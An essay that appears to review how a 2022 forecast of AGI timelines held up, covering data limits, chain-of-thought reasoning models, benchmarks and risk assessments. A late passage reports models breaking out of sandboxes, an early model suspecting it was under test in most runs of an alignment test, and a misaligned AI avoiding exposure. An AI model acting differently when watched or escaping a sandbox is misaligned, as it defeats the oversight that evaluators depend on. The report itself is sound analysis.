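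Under this rule, training with 100 times the computation requires 10 times the data. porby imagined using the computation of a million GPT3s to scale Chinchilla up to 70 trillion parameters and 1.4 quadrillion tokens, "ignoring where the tokens come from for the moment". Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that all usable public text written by humans comes to about 300 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of what porby's scenario required, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

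The commenter mocny-chlapik complained that the essay began by admitting a shortage of data and then discussed hardware. Deep learning needs both, and mocny-chlapik doubted that the field would have enough of either. porby answered that Chinchilla was a gain in capability because it showed how to get better results from the same computation. Few researchers had worked on using data efficiently because they hadn't needed to, porby wrote, and now they would. porby also argued that it must be possible to learn from less data, since humans reason better than GPT-3 without reading trillions of words.

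porby made two dated predictions about this. At least one large model would make progress on the problem by the end of 2022, and by the end of 2023 effectively all new leading models would include some technique aimed at it. The first came true almost before porby made it. In a later edit they noted that an anonymous team had submitted such an advance for review, using a model with 540 billion parameters, a few days before the essay appeared. The second is harder to check because companies had become secretive. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, gave neither the model's size nor details of its training data. Meta was more open about Llama 2 in 2023, which it trained on two trillion tokens even in the version with only seven billion parameters. That is nearly 300 tokens per parameter, and it gets more out of a small model, but it uses up data faster. The prediction was probably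 right in spirit, though "some technique" is loose enough to cover nearly anything.

porby also asked whether the field in 2025 would see datasets as "a blocker with no promising workarounds or solutions in sight". It didn't. Many researchers did see a real constraint, and in December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a large machine learning conference that pre-training as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. But Sutskever went on to list ways forward, including text that models generate themselves. Developers were already using such synthetic text, along with images and video, and reinforcement learning gave them another way to improve models without more human writing. porby had named several of these options in 2022, but their remark to mocny-chlapik that the problem didn't look very difficult was too breezy.

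Another commenter objected that a transformer trained on 10³⁰ tokens about cooking would only become very good at predicting recipes. Developers have to find or make data that shows the abilities they want, and they can't tell from the number of tokens whether they have it.

Roko, another commenter, compared the internet to coal because human writing is a store of "fossilized" intelligence, and compared the boom in large transformers to the industrial revolution that followed coal's discovery. Roko thought the supply might run short in the late 2020s and early 2030s and cause one last AI winter, a period when funding and progress shrink, until someone built AI that didn't just copy what humans already do. A final push might then come around 2040. Sutskever used nearly the same image two years later, calling data the fossil fuel of AI, so Roko had identified a real problem early. The winter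 hasn't arrived, and there is no sign of one in chip sales, but most of Roko's window is still ahead. A winter starting in 2028 would fit Roko's forecast well and would probably push AGI past porby's median.

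## Did reasoning models bear out the argument, and has AGI arrived?

Chips and data determine how much computation goes into training a model. porby also drew a conclusion from how little computation a trained model can use for each word of its answer.

### The constant-time limit

A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers, so it does about the same amount of work whether the next word completes a proverb or answers a hard arithmetic problem. GPT-3 has 96 layers and does roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations per token, two for each of its 175 billion parameters. This limits the computation available for each token, and porby described models with such a limit as working in constant time.

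Long division shows why the ceiling matters. To divide 9,176 by 37, a person works out that 37 goes into 91 twice, with 17 left over, then into 177 four times, with 29 left over, then into 296 exactly eight times. The answer is 248. Longer numbers need more work, so some division is too big for any fixed budget. A model that has to answer without showing its working can learn to handle small numbers, but no amount of training will let it divide integers of any length. (Mathematicians have shown that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can do division, but it has to get wider as the numbers get longer.)

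Models under this limit could already write passable essays, translate, and produce working code. porby inferred that these skills must be computationally simple, and that lifting the limit would make models much more capable.

The inference about simplicity goes a little too far. A phone book also gives answers in constant time, because somebody compiled it beforehand. GPT-3's parameters might likewise store the results of an enormous amount of work done in training, so constant-time answers wouldn't show that the work was easy. The commenter nlholdem made the related objection that the models were matching patterns and that AGI would need a new paradigm. But calling a skill pattern matching doesn't establish its limits, and these models did much that people had called intelligence. porby also expected architectures to change, so their argument didn't depend on the transformer being the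 final design.

A partial way around the limit already existed in 2022. Models do better at arithmetic and logic if they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. In the division above, a model that writes down the remainders 17 and 29 has only a small calculation to do at each step. A thousand tokens of working give it about a thousand times the computation of one token, and each step can build on the last. porby called this a "half-step". The computation per token was still limited, and models had mostly learned to show their working from text written by people.

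Hyperion, another commenter, objected that no fundamental limit had been lifted. That was true of the network itself, as porby conceded with the term "half-step". porby thought designs could go further but withheld the details, so Hyperion had little to examine. Later theory favours porby. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a slightly modified transformer can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if it can write a long enough chain of thought. Their proof doesn't show that training will teach a model to write the right chain.

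Florian Dietz thought the missing piece was deliberate reasoning, in which a person tries an approach, checks it and starts again. porby worried that somebody would soon supply it, and wrote on 29 September 2022, the day after publishing the essay, that AI built for reasoning might appear "in less than 2 years".

### How o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, 17 days before porby's two years ended. It was the first widely used reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives only an outline of the method, in which the model practises on problems and training strengthens the ways of thinking that work.

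The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much fuller recipe with its R1 model in January 2025. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a simple program gives each a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 answers out of 16 are correct, each correct one gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely. DeepSeek first tried this on a model that had seen no worked examples of reasoning. The model's answers grew longer, it began to recheck its steps, and its score on a hard mathematics exam rose from 16% to 71%. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start and further rounds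 of training afterwards.

OpenAI's o3, previewed in December 2024, used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. In the table, AIME is a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Announced | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | May 2024 | 12% | 51% |
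| o1 | September 2024 | 74% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 80% | 72% |
| o3 | December 2024 | 97% | 88% |

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that memorised knowledge would help little. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. Chollet noted that OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the o3 preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the computation. OpenAI had trained the preview on the public practice puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version.

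These results support porby's main inference. Models that could work for longer before answering made large gains within months. The extra time alone doesn't explain the gains, since people could already ask GPT-4o to think step by step. Reinforcement learning also trained the newer models to use that time well.

The route was less like what porby expected. o1, o3 and R1 are all still transformers that use a fixed amount of computation per token, so the half-step was enough for a very large advance without a new architecture. If anything, that made the advance easier than porby had assumed. Porby deserves some credit for the timing in the "less than 2 years" comment, though it expressed a fear about what might happen and gave no probability.

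In October 2022 porby also wrote that their timelines would shorten if reinforcement learning began to progress equally fast. By that standard, the reasoning models should have moved porby's median earlier. Whether they did is unknown, because porby's last public estimate came nine months before o1. The new training also weakens the case for porby's lower P(doom). It gives a single reward at the end of a chain thousands of tokens long, which is close to the rare and distant rewards that porby's optimism did not cover.

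### Are the gains only longer answers?

Much of the improvement comes from using more computation each time the model answers. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much computation at answer time raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take a 10,000-fold increase.

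A developer pays for training once but pays for long answers every time someone asks a question. Willison noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that running the o3 preview in its cheaper mode on 400 puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle. If price rose in proportion to computation, the more expensive mode would have cost over $1.1 million.

Scaling up reinforcement learning also took little extra computation at first because developers had done so little of it. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 appeared to use as much computation for reinforcement learning as for the earlier stage of training. At that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total computation for training by about 5.5. One could therefore conclude in late 2025 that the easy gains were nearly over and AGI was further off than it looked.

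This is a good argument about cost, but it barely weakens porby's argument. porby argued that models would do much more once they could do more computation per answer, which can be true even if the answers are expensive. An AI that needed a million dollars of computing to design a weapon would still be dangerous. The prediction of a slowdown has also held up poorly so far.

### From olympiad problems to open ones

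METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress on software tasks using a "50% time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. The faster pace in 2025 might have been a single jump when o3 came out. GPT-5, released that August, disappointed people who had expected progress to speed up sharply.

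METR then began to run out of hard tasks for measuring AI models. Its set had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

Progress in mathematics was even faster. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, enough for a gold medal, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). All the AI systems that won gold that year failed the hardest problem. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems had perfect scores a year later, and that by mid-August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that computer proof checkers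 accepted. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and OpenAI published the solution in September.

AI did less well on everyday projects. Planned Obsolescence found no sign that an AI had organised a 100-guest wedding from start to finish, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party. AI agents had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, but they played the card game Slay the Spire 2 much worse than a strong human player.

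AI also still needed a good deal of human help to build AI. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both could be true if the help became useful very recently, but only the October report includes a measurement.

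### Marcus's five tests

In mid-2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of deep learning, used *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* to offer Musk a $100,000 bet against AGI by 2029. Marcus listed five things he predicted AI still wouldn't be able to do in 2029, and he would lose if AI could do at least three. porby remarked that passing three would mean AGI was extremely close, if not already present. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to pass all three. porby didn't mention this condition, but it is reasonable for a test of general intelligence.

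**Watch a film and explain what is going on.** Google's Gemini 1.5 could already answer questions about a 44-minute silent film in February 2024. Marcus set a stricter standard in a later bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Under its terms, the AI must follow the plot twists of a film it hasn't seen before, know when to laugh and invent nothing in its summary. No judged attempt has turned up, so the test is still open.

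One test is whether an AI can read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, and the hard part is reliability. *One Thousand and One Pairs*, a 2024 paper by Marzena Karpinska and colleagues, tested models on recent novels using pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. The best model, GPT-4o, judged both claims correctly in 56% of pairs, while human readers managed about 97%. GPT-4o came before the reasoning models, so this result is weak evidence about the AI of 2026. A current model probably passes the test in its ordinary sense, but that is a guess.

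AI fails the test of **cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen**. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no deployed humanoid robot was anywhere near 1% as productive as a human.

Marcus's test requires AI to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, including through conversations with a non-expert. AI agents have written a C compiler and a web browser, which would take a person weeks or months, but they worked from very precise specifications and the programs had flaws. AI hasn't passed the test as written, and few human programmers could.

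**Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.** AI has come closest to passing this test. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came with a computer-checked proof, and formalising new research like this is harder than formalising most published proofs. The clarified version of the test requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, using only results that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics. Nobody seems to have reported that exact trial, but a current system would probably do well.

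Of the five tests, one looks nearly settled, one is probably within reach, one is open and two aren't passed. Whether AI has passed three depends mostly on how well it must understand films and novels. Marcus, who is much stricter, said on 2 September 2026 that "approximately zero" of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage had been solved. Four of those ten come from the original five. He made that estimate before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and it is now hard to defend for the mathematical test.

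### Could existing AI threaten humanity?

The five tests are only a stand-in for porby's definition, which is about danger. A brilliant reader of novels might be harmless.

Developers' risk assessments bear more directly on whether AGI has arrived, but they often measure something slightly different. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model as low. Such a rating depends on how the model tends to behave as well as on what it can do. A very dangerous but well-behaved AI would count as AGI for porby and could still be rated low-risk.

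Good behaviour in tests is also less reassuring when a model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment test.

Assessments of weapons risk are more useful because they concern capability. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for help with novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Known weapons could kill many people, but a threat to humanity's survival would more plausibly come from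 something new.

There is less evidence about how useful such help is in practice. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), gave 153 novices biology tasks in a real laboratory. Access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the core set of tasks. The models were more than a year older than Mythos 5.2, and the result doesn't show what an expert could do with a better model.

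On this evidence, probably no publicly known model is AGI in porby's sense. This is quite uncertain, because the assessments come mostly from the companies that make the models, and those companies have stronger unreleased models, which porby's definition also covers.

### The case against AGI by 2030

In April 2025, a sceptic who expected no AGI by 2030 could point to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that people could still solve. GPT-4.5 scored under 1% and o3 about 4%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's contest reached 24%. The contest limited entrants' computing power, and in February 2026 a version of Google's Gemini 3 without that limit scored about 85%. The sceptic had also described progress as slow and incremental, which now looks wrong, and thought AGI would need deep scientific discoveries that could easily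 take decades. AGI could still need those discoveries, but AI has advanced a long way without them.

Other parts of the case have held up better. Marcus argued in 2022 that deep learning handles common situations well and rare ones badly, which still describes AI that can prove theorems but can't reliably run a wedding. Robots remain far behind, and the economic effects are modest. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes an October study in which coding agents increased the amount of code written but not the amount of finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough.

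Unreliability is a much better argument against AI replacing most workers by 2030 than against AGI in porby's sense. Someone using AI to design a weapon can throw away nine bad designs and keep the tenth. A misaligned AI acting alone would need to be far more reliable, since a single mistake could expose it.
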